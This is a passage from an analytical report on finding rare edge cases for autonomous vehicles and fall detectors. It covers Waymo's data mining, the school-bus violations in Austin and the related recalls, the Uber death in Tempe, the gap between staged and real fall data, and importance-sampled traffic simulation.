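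Among 19 competition entries, Xu and colleagues found only a loose relation between distance error and the new Rater Feedback Score. An entry called WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors but a much lower Rater Feedback Score than most, and one called HMVLM showed the reverse. Xu and colleagues conclude that the field needs the new score. Their evidence for it is modest, because it shows that the two measures disagree but not that the new one predicts crashes better.

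In a separate check, they added features expected to help a model in rare scenes, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. Training on the rare segments contributed 0.08 of that gain. Poutine scored highest among the entries with published reports, at 7.986, but it had trained with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, so some of its lead may reflect skill at ending up inside the boxes.

### What the search can miss

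The filter's most serious weakness is its dependence on auto-labels. Koopman's early perception system, for example, had trouble detecting people in yellow clothing. If a detector misses a road worker in a yellow vest, the recording has no pedestrian label at that spot, no pedestrian rule applies to it, and the clip stays among the 6.38 million discarded miles. A validation team most needs the scenes that its perception model gets wrong, and searching that model's output is a poor way to find them. The multimodal models help somewhat, but only where their mistakes differ from the detector's.

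Nobody knows how many cases the filter missed, but Waymo could estimate the number by having reviewers watch a random sample of the discarded footage. If the filter missed as many cases as it found, reviewers would find one in every 17 hours of video. To estimate the total missed to within 20%, they would need to find 96, which would take about 1,650 hours. That is six times the effort of reviewing everything the filter kept, but less than a year's work for one person.

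The claim that these scenes are rarer than those in other data sets rests on scores from a language model. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro front-camera footage from several data sets and asked it to score rarity from 0 to 100. Their own data set scored much higher than the others, with an average of about 93 for its top tenth. But the prompt defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, and the team had used Gemini to find some of the scenes. The scores show that Gemini rated the scenes as unusual, but they don't measure how often such scenes occur.

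Rare scenes are also not necessarily dangerous. The criteria include encounters with cable cars at intersections, which are unusual in most of America but routine in San Francisco. A car overtaking a lone cyclist on a narrow street can be dangerous, but it meets neither of the cyclist criteria, which require a group of cyclists or a rider losing control.

Finally, the test is open-loop, meaning the model proposes a path but nothing in the recording reacts to it. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation and attribute it to the cost of simulating sensors realistically. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded data "insufficient" because the surrounding traffic does not respond to what the car does.

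### Other ways to search a fleet's data

Waymo's researchers started from a list of categories, whereas Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, says its tool Meteor starts from a failure. According to the company's account in CBINEWS's Chinese-language article *解析长尾挑战* (2026), Meteor finds an event that the driving system handled badly, such as an obstacle it did not detect, and proposes a cause, perhaps that the object was low, small and similar in colour to the road. It turns that hypothesis into a search query, retrieves similar scenes from millions of hours of recordings, and checks whether the system fails on those too. If it does, Meteor selects examples for training.

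This is a sensible way to look for the shared causes that would make Koopman's heavy tail easier to deal with. But Mobileye says Meteor excludes "black swan" events that are very unlikely to recur, so it doesn't cover the rarest cases in the tail. Meteor also requires some evidence that the first failure happened, which is hard to get when the system detected nothing.

Mobileye says that where real examples remain scarce, its companion tool, Genario, rebuilds a failure as a photorealistic synthetic scene and then varies the weather, light, road layout and obstacle. The company describes this as a supplement to real recordings. The article gives no measured results for either tool.

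In a qualitative comparison in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) rate both simulation and generative AI as poor at covering rare events, and real driving as limited. They propose selecting data inside the car as it drives, to avoid transmitting and storing uneventful footage.

An onboard trigger can be a rule, such as a threshold on deceleration, or a semantic condition, such as the presence of an animal. It can also respond to errors, as in shadow mode, where a model runs without controlling the car and the car records moments when the model and the driver disagree. A fourth kind compares each new moment with the data set collected so far and gives a higher score to what the data set lacks, much as Schmidt and colleagues define an edge case by its distance from the training data.

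Shadow mode partly solves the problem of the overlooked road worker. If a human driver brakes hard for someone the model has not detected, the disagreement marks the scene even though no label does. A driverless car has no such driver to compare with. On-board selection also permanently discards footage. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem because Waymo can search its logs again with a better filter. A fleet with on-board triggers cannot recover discarded footage, and it can estimate what it missed only if it also records some moments at random.

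A fourth approach is to search for dangerous scenes directly. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk along recorded paths with a formula that combines a model of the risk a driver would perceive with physical quantities such as kinetic energy. Calculating this frame by frame is too slow for a large archive, so they train a network to predict it from a short stretch of traffic and then rank scenes by the prediction. The "driver-perceived" risk in the training labels is therefore calculated rather than reported by drivers.

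On a traffic data set called FLUID, the method reached an AUC of 0.792, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen hazardous scene above a randomly chosen harmless one about 79% of the time. That beat an earlier method by 9.1%, but false alarms would be a much bigger problem in fleet logs. A screener of about this quality might catch three quarters of the hazards while flagging a quarter of the harmless scenes. If one scene in 3,000 is hazardous, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each hazard it found. Flagging only the top-ranked scenes would reduce the false alarms but miss more hazards. The method also takes the positions of other road users as its input, so it assigns no risk to a pedestrian the sensors missed.

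### What 200 million driverless miles have settled

Waymo reported in August 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. That is enough driving to draw many conclusions about the more common kinds of crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports Waymo's estimates that, through 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Understanding AI also reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and judged that the company probably could not have prevented most of them.

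Waymo writes that "it's impossible to find every edge case on the road" and relies on simulation to discover some of the rarest. An automated "Critic" looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. How much the Critic misses matters as much as how much the mining filter missed.

Waymo's researchers had listed some of its 2026 types of failure the year before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the American road-safety regulator in May, covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It describes six such events in Phoenix in April and seven cars that drove between cones near San Francisco on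 18 May. Waymo had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and reports that three more cars entered a coned-off closure a few days after another software update on 6 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered a closure on 5 November, the day before that update. If these are the same three cars, the incident is not evidence against the November software, but it is still evidence against the June fix.

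On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. A second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, which was also on the researchers' list. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, and regulators were also asking why its cars had kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix.

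Listing a type of scene and collecting examples of it is therefore not enough. One reason may be that the examples did not cover the right combinations. In WOD-E2E, freeway scenes are most prominent among the cut-ins, so a team could have many construction scenes but few on freeways. Another reason is that a test scene with one hazard cannot show how a car chooses between two. The recall report attributes some of the entries to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

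This is consistent with the crash figures. According to Claims Journal, Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not include them.

As a robotaxi service expands, its cars keep meeting new situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities meeting situations they have no script for. On the Fourth of July, Waymo's cars blocked intersections after San Francisco's fireworks show, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Small (2026). Waymo calls such moments edge cases. The Next Web objects to that label for flooding: "floods are not edge cases. They are weather." The objection seems to apply to the holiday crowds too. Such events are rare per mile but certain to happen every year, so a team can put them on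 a test list without searching any logs.

Potter reports that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it reopens the freeways to them. By the 3/r rule, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without wrongly entering any to show with 95% confidence that they wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would have to be separate, because seven cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one.

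## Case reports: the danger of collecting examples on the road

A company that collects rare cases by driving on public roads exposes other people, such as road workers at a closure, to its cars in the situations those cars handle worst. One of the best-documented examples involves Waymo's robotaxis and school buses in Austin, Texas.

### Nineteen violations on camera

American school buses flash red lights and swing out stop signs while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop and wait. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a media report of this incident prompted the federal investigation that began on 17 October.

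The Atlanta case also led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to search its own recordings. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to a district police chief cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Software picks out possible violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and school police decide which deserve a citation.

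Searching for rare scenes in footage from school-bus cameras does not rely on the car's perception, unlike Waymo's own search. The camera on the bus records the car even if the car fails to recognise the bus.

The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. That is about 1.5 a week.

### One fix, counted twice

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

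So an update to one part of the system broke behaviour that depended on another part. Koopman was warning of this danger when he said that updates can invalidate earlier experience. A set of school-bus examples would have helped only if Waymo tested every new release against it and the examples ran long enough for a waiting car to start moving again.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed new software on its cars between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* counts the update and the recall as two failed repairs, but the recall report describes only one repair.

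In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the updated software when all five occurred, so they show that its reassurance was premature but not that the software had failed.

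Later violations are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district on a car that passed a bus on 1 December, after the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives four more dates, which bring the total to 24:

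| Period | State of the November software | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed across the fleet | 14 |
| After the 5 November letter, to 14 November | Installation under way | 5 |
| 1 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 | Installed on every affected car | 5 |

Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin count is too small to confirm this. Because of holidays, schools held only about five weeks of classes between 17 November and mid-January, and the earlier rate would have produced about eight violations in that time. A count of eight routinely varies by about three either way.

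Waymo's account of the fault may also be incomplete. The company attributed 12 citations to the behaviour it had repaired, which leaves at least seven of the district's 19 violations unexplained. Koopman says that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas the recall describes cars "stopped or stopping" that then set off again.

### Seven buses in a parking lot

Austin ISD asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each school morning and four each afternoon, when the buses were busiest. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

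In early December the district offered Waymo a safer way to gather examples, using the district's parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the session lasted four hours and the district's staff did everything Waymo asked. Waymo described it as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions".

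Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that "another two or three violations" followed. The district's dated list includes violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. These do not show that the recordings were useless, because the cars involved may not have been running software that used them. In January Waymo said it was still "reviewing these learnings". Finding out how well staged recordings predict behaviour on the road would take a separate experiment.

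The session shows that part of this problem was easy to stage. Flashing lights and extended stop signs look much the same with no children nearby, and engineers can repeat each arrangement in a parking lot. Staging the rest of the scene is harder, because on a real street other drivers may ignore the bus.

### The worker who answered "No"

Other drivers ignored the school bus on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, used video to reconstruct the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

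At about 7:55 in the morning, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way, with no barrier between the two directions of traffic, was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo car's right. The worker replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind followed. Six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, had passed the bus without a crash.

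The worker had mislabelled an edge case while it was happening. In an ordinary data set, a second annotator might catch such a mistake months before anyone trains a model on it. Here the car resumed driving after one person's answer. Silva Neto and colleagues doubted the wisdom of relying on a single labelling chain, and their concern is more serious when the label goes straight to a moving vehicle.

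The question was also poorly suited to collecting data. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown which part the worker got wrong. A mistaken "No" is more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes", because it can send the car towards a child rather than delay an empty car. Waymo could therefore require a second opinion only when the first answer would allow the car to proceed. That would reduce the risk unless the same poor view misled both workers.

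The NTSB is still investigating the cause, so it is too early to blame the worker, the video link or the wording of the question. But the sequence differs from the one in the recall report, where the car's own software determined that the car was blocking the bus. The district counts both as the same violation. An engineer who collected all 24 recordings under the label "passed a school bus" would mix failures that may need different repairs.

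### What the federal query adds

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. A query is a step in an investigation and does not establish that the repair failed.

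NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after that date, but the Austin list can't account for this, since only five of its 24 violations did. If NHTSA counted the 19 earlier violations, it must also have counted at least 20 later ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is confidential.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This can be true despite the later incidents, which may have happened before March or never led to a citation. If Waymo's statement is complete, it is encouraging, because it covers roughly 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holiday. By the 3/r rule, 20 weeks without a citation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in Austin in autumn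 2025. This assumes that the cars met buses as often as before and that those buses had working cameras. Many districts have no such cameras, so a violation there may go unrecorded outside Waymo's own logs.

### Injuries inside the test cars

While a system is still under development, companies often put a test driver behind the wheel to take over when it makes a mistake. This gives other road users some protection, but the drivers themselves get hurt. TechCrunch obtained injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, and published its findings on 27 August 2026. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) recounts that the records show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 among drivers testing cars for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

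Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Most of the injuries at Waymo and Zoox were sprains and whiplash, but some were serious. One Waymo car braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. In another, the steering wheel spun while the car was reversing and bent the driver's hand until he heard a crack.

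Braking for children may well have been the right decision, but it still injured someone. Other injuries came from mistakes. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that, as of July 2026, their cars were still braking hard for things the system had wrongly detected. An annotator can deal with a false alarm in a recorded data set in a few seconds, but a false alarm on the road can injure a driver and keep them off work for months.

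The figure of 24 is not enough to judge how dangerous the job is, because it comes without the number of hours the drivers worked or miles they drove. It also excludes any injuries that employers did not report.

### The death in Tempe

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a car slower to react, but this moves the risk to people outside it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes the final seconds before the crash.

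The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

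The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. By the time the delay ended, it was too late to avoid the pedestrian.

The test driver was supposed to prevent this, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Test drivers who watch a mostly competent system for hours have little to do, and their attention is most likely to lapse when they rarely need to intervene. The rarity of edge cases therefore makes them hard to collect and also weakens the main safeguard for collecting them.

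Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software. The company told investigators that this version classified Herzberg correctly and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The test case came from her death, but Uber's developers could have staged it on a closed track with a dummy and a bicycle if they had thought of it. Passing the test was also weak evidence that the software would handle other pedestrians correctly, since the developers already knew the answer in this case.

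### Staging a near miss in the air

A delivery drone must detect other aircraft early enough to avoid them, but close encounters are rare, so Amazon staged them instead of waiting for them to happen by accident. For its Airborne Object Tracking data set, released in 2021, it arranged for one aircraft to fly within view of another that carried cameras. The data set contains 4,943 sequences of about two minutes each, recorded at ten images a second, or nearly six million images in all.

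Planning helps with labelling as well as safety. When both aircraft carry satellite positioning, the team knows how far apart they are in each image, so an annotator does not have to estimate the distance from a speck a few pixels wide. The team has no such record for other aircraft that appear by chance.

Flying two aircraft towards each other on purpose requires agreed routes and enough separation to survive a mistake by either pilot. Keeping them apart loses less information than one might expect, because the most useful images come from the part of the encounter that is still safe. A detector has to spot the other aircraft long before it is close. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, a detection at one kilometre leaves about eight seconds to turn away.

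But the separation changes how the encounter looks on camera. On a true collision course at constant speed, the other aircraft stays at almost the same point in the image and grows. If the pilots keep 150 metres of height between them, the second aircraft appears about 3 degrees above the first one's path at three kilometres and more than 8 degrees above it at one kilometre. A detector trained on such encounters could learn to rely on that upward drift, which would be missing on a true collision course, the case that matters most. Varying the separation and direction of approach would make the drift a less reliable cue, but it would not produce a true collision course.

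Staging also works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. Amazon's planners knew that a drone might meet a helicopter, but a planner staging a stopped bus in Austin might not have thought to include a remote worker giving the wrong answer.

### From a case to a rate

One well-recorded case can prove that a failure is possible and show the order in which things went wrong. For some safety standards, one case is also enough to show a breach. Koopman argues that in any specific situation a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A careful driver waits for a school bus with its signals on, so each clear recording of a robotaxi driving past one shows a breach, however many other buses the robotaxi waited for.

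Comparing the cars with human drivers requires a citation rate. Waymo's cars received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations the district had issued by January. Koopman divides those 24 by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12%, and estimates that the figure for human drivers is closer to 1%. He indicates that the comparison is rough. A robotaxi drives for much of the day, and the difference would disappear if it met 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car.

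The district also pointed out that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo did much worse if its whole fleet is counted as one driver. That comparison is a fair test of whether the company corrected its software, but not a fair measure of how often each car breaks the law.

General crash statistics cannot fill the gap. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports a crash rate for Waymo 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The Austin violations and the closed-lane incidents on freeways caused no crashes, so they do not affect that figure.

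The 24 videos of violations in Austin don't show how often the cars met a stopped school bus, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The cars failed at about one bus in 40 if they had 1,000 such encounters, but at about one in 4,000 if they had 100,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle.

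## Experiments with staged, simulated and generated cases

The recording session in Austin did not establish how well staged examples predict behaviour on the road. Researchers have directly compared staged falls with real ones. An older person who falls and cannot get up may lie on the floor for hours, so engineers build wearable sensors that detect a fall and call for help. Testing them on real falls is slow, because recording 100 falls takes an estimated 100,000 days of monitoring. Most developers have instead asked healthy volunteers to fall onto mats.

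### Staged falls and real ones

In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) ran 13 published algorithms on recordings from a sensor worn on the lower back. The recordings included 32 real falls, mostly from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. The researchers discarded three falls in which the impact exceeded the sensor's range, leaving 29. They measured false alarms on 1,170 one-minute stretches in which participants moved about without falling.

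On average, the 13 algorithms detected 57% of the falls (sensitivity) and correctly raised no alarm in 83% of the other stretches (specificity). Two of them distort both averages. Their designers recommend setting the alarm threshold from the falls in the database, so Bagalà and colleagues set it to detect all 29. As a result, these two also raised an alarm in more than 80% of the other stretches. The remaining 11 algorithms had an average sensitivity of about 49% and a specificity of about 95%.

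The algorithm with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity had scored 100% on both in its developers' own tests, which included 240 staged falls, with 0.6 false alarms a day. It detected 24 of the 29 real falls, or 83%, with a specificity of 97%. Because the sample is small, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to 94%. The algorithm also raised false alarms in 3% of the stretches of ordinary activity. There were 39 of these, more than the number of falls it detected.

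Staged falls differ from real ones in several ways. Volunteers know they are about to fall, and *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) notes that their movements contain "intent-to-fall" cues. In the real falls, patients landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table, and often did not end up lying down, which many of the detection algorithms required before raising an alarm. Falls onto a bed or against a wall also produced impacts below the algorithms' thresholds.

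Commercial devices have shown even larger gaps. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, cite a device whose manufacturer reported that it detected about 94% of staged falls. When independent researchers gave it to 18 people, it detected 25% of their real falls. Another device detected 19% of falls in a nursing home.

These results could mean that staged falls are poor training material or that real falls are harder to detect. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, make it possible to separate these explanations. They trained six methods on staged falls and tested them on 150 real falls from 54 people, then trained the same methods on real falls as well. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a method detects most falls and raises few false alarms.

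| Method | Trained and tested on staged falls | Trained on staged, tested on real | Trained and tested on real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Quant | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Both explanations are partly right. Even when trained on real falls, Mantis scores 0.15 lower on real falls than on staged ones. Training it on staged falls instead lowers its score on real falls by another 0.33.

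The staged scores are also a poor basis for choosing a method. Mantis came first on staged falls but tied for fourth on real ones, while FallLM went from last to first, although its lead over Quant could be due to chance. FallLM's features include the force of the impact in absolute units, which are comparable between laboratory and real falls. Most of the other methods had learned the particular shape of a staged fall. In the tests on real falls, 85% of WEASEL's alarms were correct, but it detected only 24% of the falls.

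Some studies report much better transfer. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, a model trained on staged falls that imitated the most common circumstances of older people's falls detected 8 of 10 real ones, with very few false alarms. *A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* lists models trained on staged falls with sensitivities of 87% to 93% on real falls from the same repository that Aderinola and colleagues used. But some of the tests were very small. The 87% comes from *TinyFallNet*, which used 15 real falls, so the model detected 13 of them, a result compatible with a true sensitivity of 60%. The model with 93% sensitivity had a specificity of only 73%. Careful staging probably helps, but these samples are too small to show how much.

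Aderinola and colleagues varied how many of their 112 real training falls the methods received, and most methods came close to their best scores with only 28 to 56. Training on real falls doesn't eliminate errors, though. Palmerini and colleagues trained and tested on 143 real falls and detected over 80% of them, with roughly one false alarm every two hours.

Researchers can collect real falls faster by monitoring people who fall often. Nine people supplied 30 of the 32 falls that Bagalà and colleagues recorded. But patients with a rare disease may not fall the way other people do.

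### Twelve thousand generated accidents

Video generators offer another substitute. For *OmniFall* (2025), Schneider, Marinov and colleagues used the generator Wan 2.2 to produce 12,000 five-second clips, with prompts that varied the person, the setting, the camera and the cause of the fall. They also combined eight existing collections of staged falls, then trained the same video model on each source and tested it on real accidents caught on camera.

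A model trained on a single staged collection could reach an F1 of 100% on that collection's own test falls but only 59% on the genuine ones. Training on all eight collections gave 61.2%, on the generated clips 64.2%, and on both 65.6%. The generated clips probably worked well because they covered over a thousand settings, including outdoor ones, whereas actors had performed most of the staged falls in a few rooms.

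Adding real accidents to the training data raised the score to 76.0%. Only a tenth of the 818 real videos were used for training, so about 80 clips raised the score by more than 10 points. Earlier, adding 12,000 generated clips to the staged ones had raised it by about 4. Part of the gain from real clips may come from the model learning the look of that video collection, since the test clips came from it too. Even so, the result strongly supports obtaining a few real examples before generating many more artificial ones.

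The generator often showed people smiling as they fell, and some clips looked like slow motion. Schneider and colleagues corrected these problems by changing the prompts, screened all 12,000 clips, and regenerated those with implausible motion. Screening can catch faults visible in a single clip, but it cannot reveal that a common type of fall is missing from the collection. Schneider and colleagues also warn that the generator may misrepresent groups of people who were scarce in its training data.

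Two general-purpose models not trained specifically on falls scored about 68% on the genuine accidents, slightly above the best result from staged and generated data. They were much worse at recognising somebody who had already fallen and could not get up, and usually described the person as lying down. Generated clips had an advantage over staged ones here, because actors tend to stand up as soon as the fall is over. But even the model trained on genuine accidents reached only 53.6% on this task.

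Testing whether a model can detect accidents requires genuine accidents in the test set. In *Simulation-to-Real Trip-Fall Detection with Continuous-Wave Doppler Radar*, a model trained only on simulated radar signals scored 0.912, against 0.748 for one trained on measurements. However, the test falls were staged by ten participants, who fell in eight directions from three set positions. The result shows that simulation can replace a laboratory session, but not whether either model would detect a genuine accident.

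### Making simulated traffic dangerous

Simulation removes much of the labelling work. The software places every car and pedestrian in the scene, so it has the correct label for each one, including a child hidden behind a van. But realistic simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so a team would have to simulate an enormous number of miles to see many crashes.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, deal with this by training the surrounding cars to drive dangerously at well-chosen moments. This is a form of importance sampling, which is difficult here because a drive consists of many short time steps, and at each step several cars could do something different.

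Let s be the positions and speeds of all the cars at a given step, and u what the surrounding cars do next. Let P(u|s) be the probability of that action in ordinary traffic, and q(u|s) its probability in the altered traffic. A drive then counts with the weight

W = ∏ P(u|s) / q(u|s),

where the product runs over all the time steps. Suppose that drivers would cut in at a particular moment once in 10,000 times, and the altered traffic does so once in 10. A crash that follows counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. If it took two such moves, it counts as a millionth.

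If the software altered every step, the weight would be a product of hundreds of factors and would vary greatly from one drive to the next. Feng and colleagues therefore change traffic only at critical moments, so nearly all the factors equal 1. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that such sparse changes were enough, but they chose them with hand-written rules. In the 2023 version, a neural network learns when to intervene. It trains only on critical steps, for the reasons Liu and Feng later explained in their work on the curse of rarity. On a simulated two-lane highway, training skipped 99.78% of the steps.

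On that highway, the altered traffic produced about three crashes per 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 per 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Each crash in altered traffic therefore counted, on average, as roughly 1/20,000 of a crash. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, ordinary traffic needed 190 million tests and altered traffic about 91,000, which is 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was smaller than 20,000-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. A few heavily weighted crashes dominated the weighted total, so altered traffic needed about 290 crashes to match the precision that ordinary traffic reached with about 30.

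Across their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The largest came on physical test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones and needed fewer than 160 tests on each track.

They also call the estimates unbiased, meaning that the altered traffic produces the same results on average as the ordinary simulated traffic. Any error in how often the simulated drivers cut in therefore carries over to the estimates. The simulated hazards were other vehicles on roads of different shapes, with no snow, fallen trees or pedestrians in yellow vests.

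In a later paper from the same group, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The mix of crash types was also similar. The match is valuable, but it concerns human drivers. If the developers tuned the simulator to such records, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked.

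They then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated about 3,000 crashes per million miles, a thousand times the human rate. The dangerous traffic was still useful for finding faults, where the exact rate did not matter. In one roundabout, a car edging into Autoware's path made the software replan its route and get stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed list of test scenes could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault.

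The most serious omission is perception. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's cameras and fed it the true positions of everything around it. In separate tests of particular skills, Autoware hit nobody at crosswalks but still hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs when the person crossed elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg was doing when Uber's test car killed her. Good perception would not have prevented these collisions, and a team that tests only its detector would never find them. But a car whose cameras cannot see road workers would also get a perfect score in the simulation, as long as it steered well.

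Unequal weights also create a risk that the estimate will leave out the crashes caused by some move, if the software wrongly classifies that move as harmless and never tries it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the safeguard of drawing each altered move from a mixture of ordinary behaviour and behaviour chosen for its danger, so that every move that occurs in ordinary traffic has some chance of appearing.

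A more convincing check would be to simulate a driving system with a known road record and compare the predicted crash rate with the actual one. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to allow this for the more common kinds of crash. Although the speed-up is well established, the accuracy for automated cars will not be until somebody does this check.

### Driving with the network's eyes

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) describes a test rig at the University of Wuppertal that uses human drivers to find perception errors in simulation. Two people sit at separate steering wheels that control the same simulated car. One drives while seeing only a neural network's interpretation of the scene, in which each pixel is coloured by class, such as "road" or "pedestrian". The other sees the ordinary image and takes over when the driving becomes dangerous. The computer then saves the previous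 three seconds.

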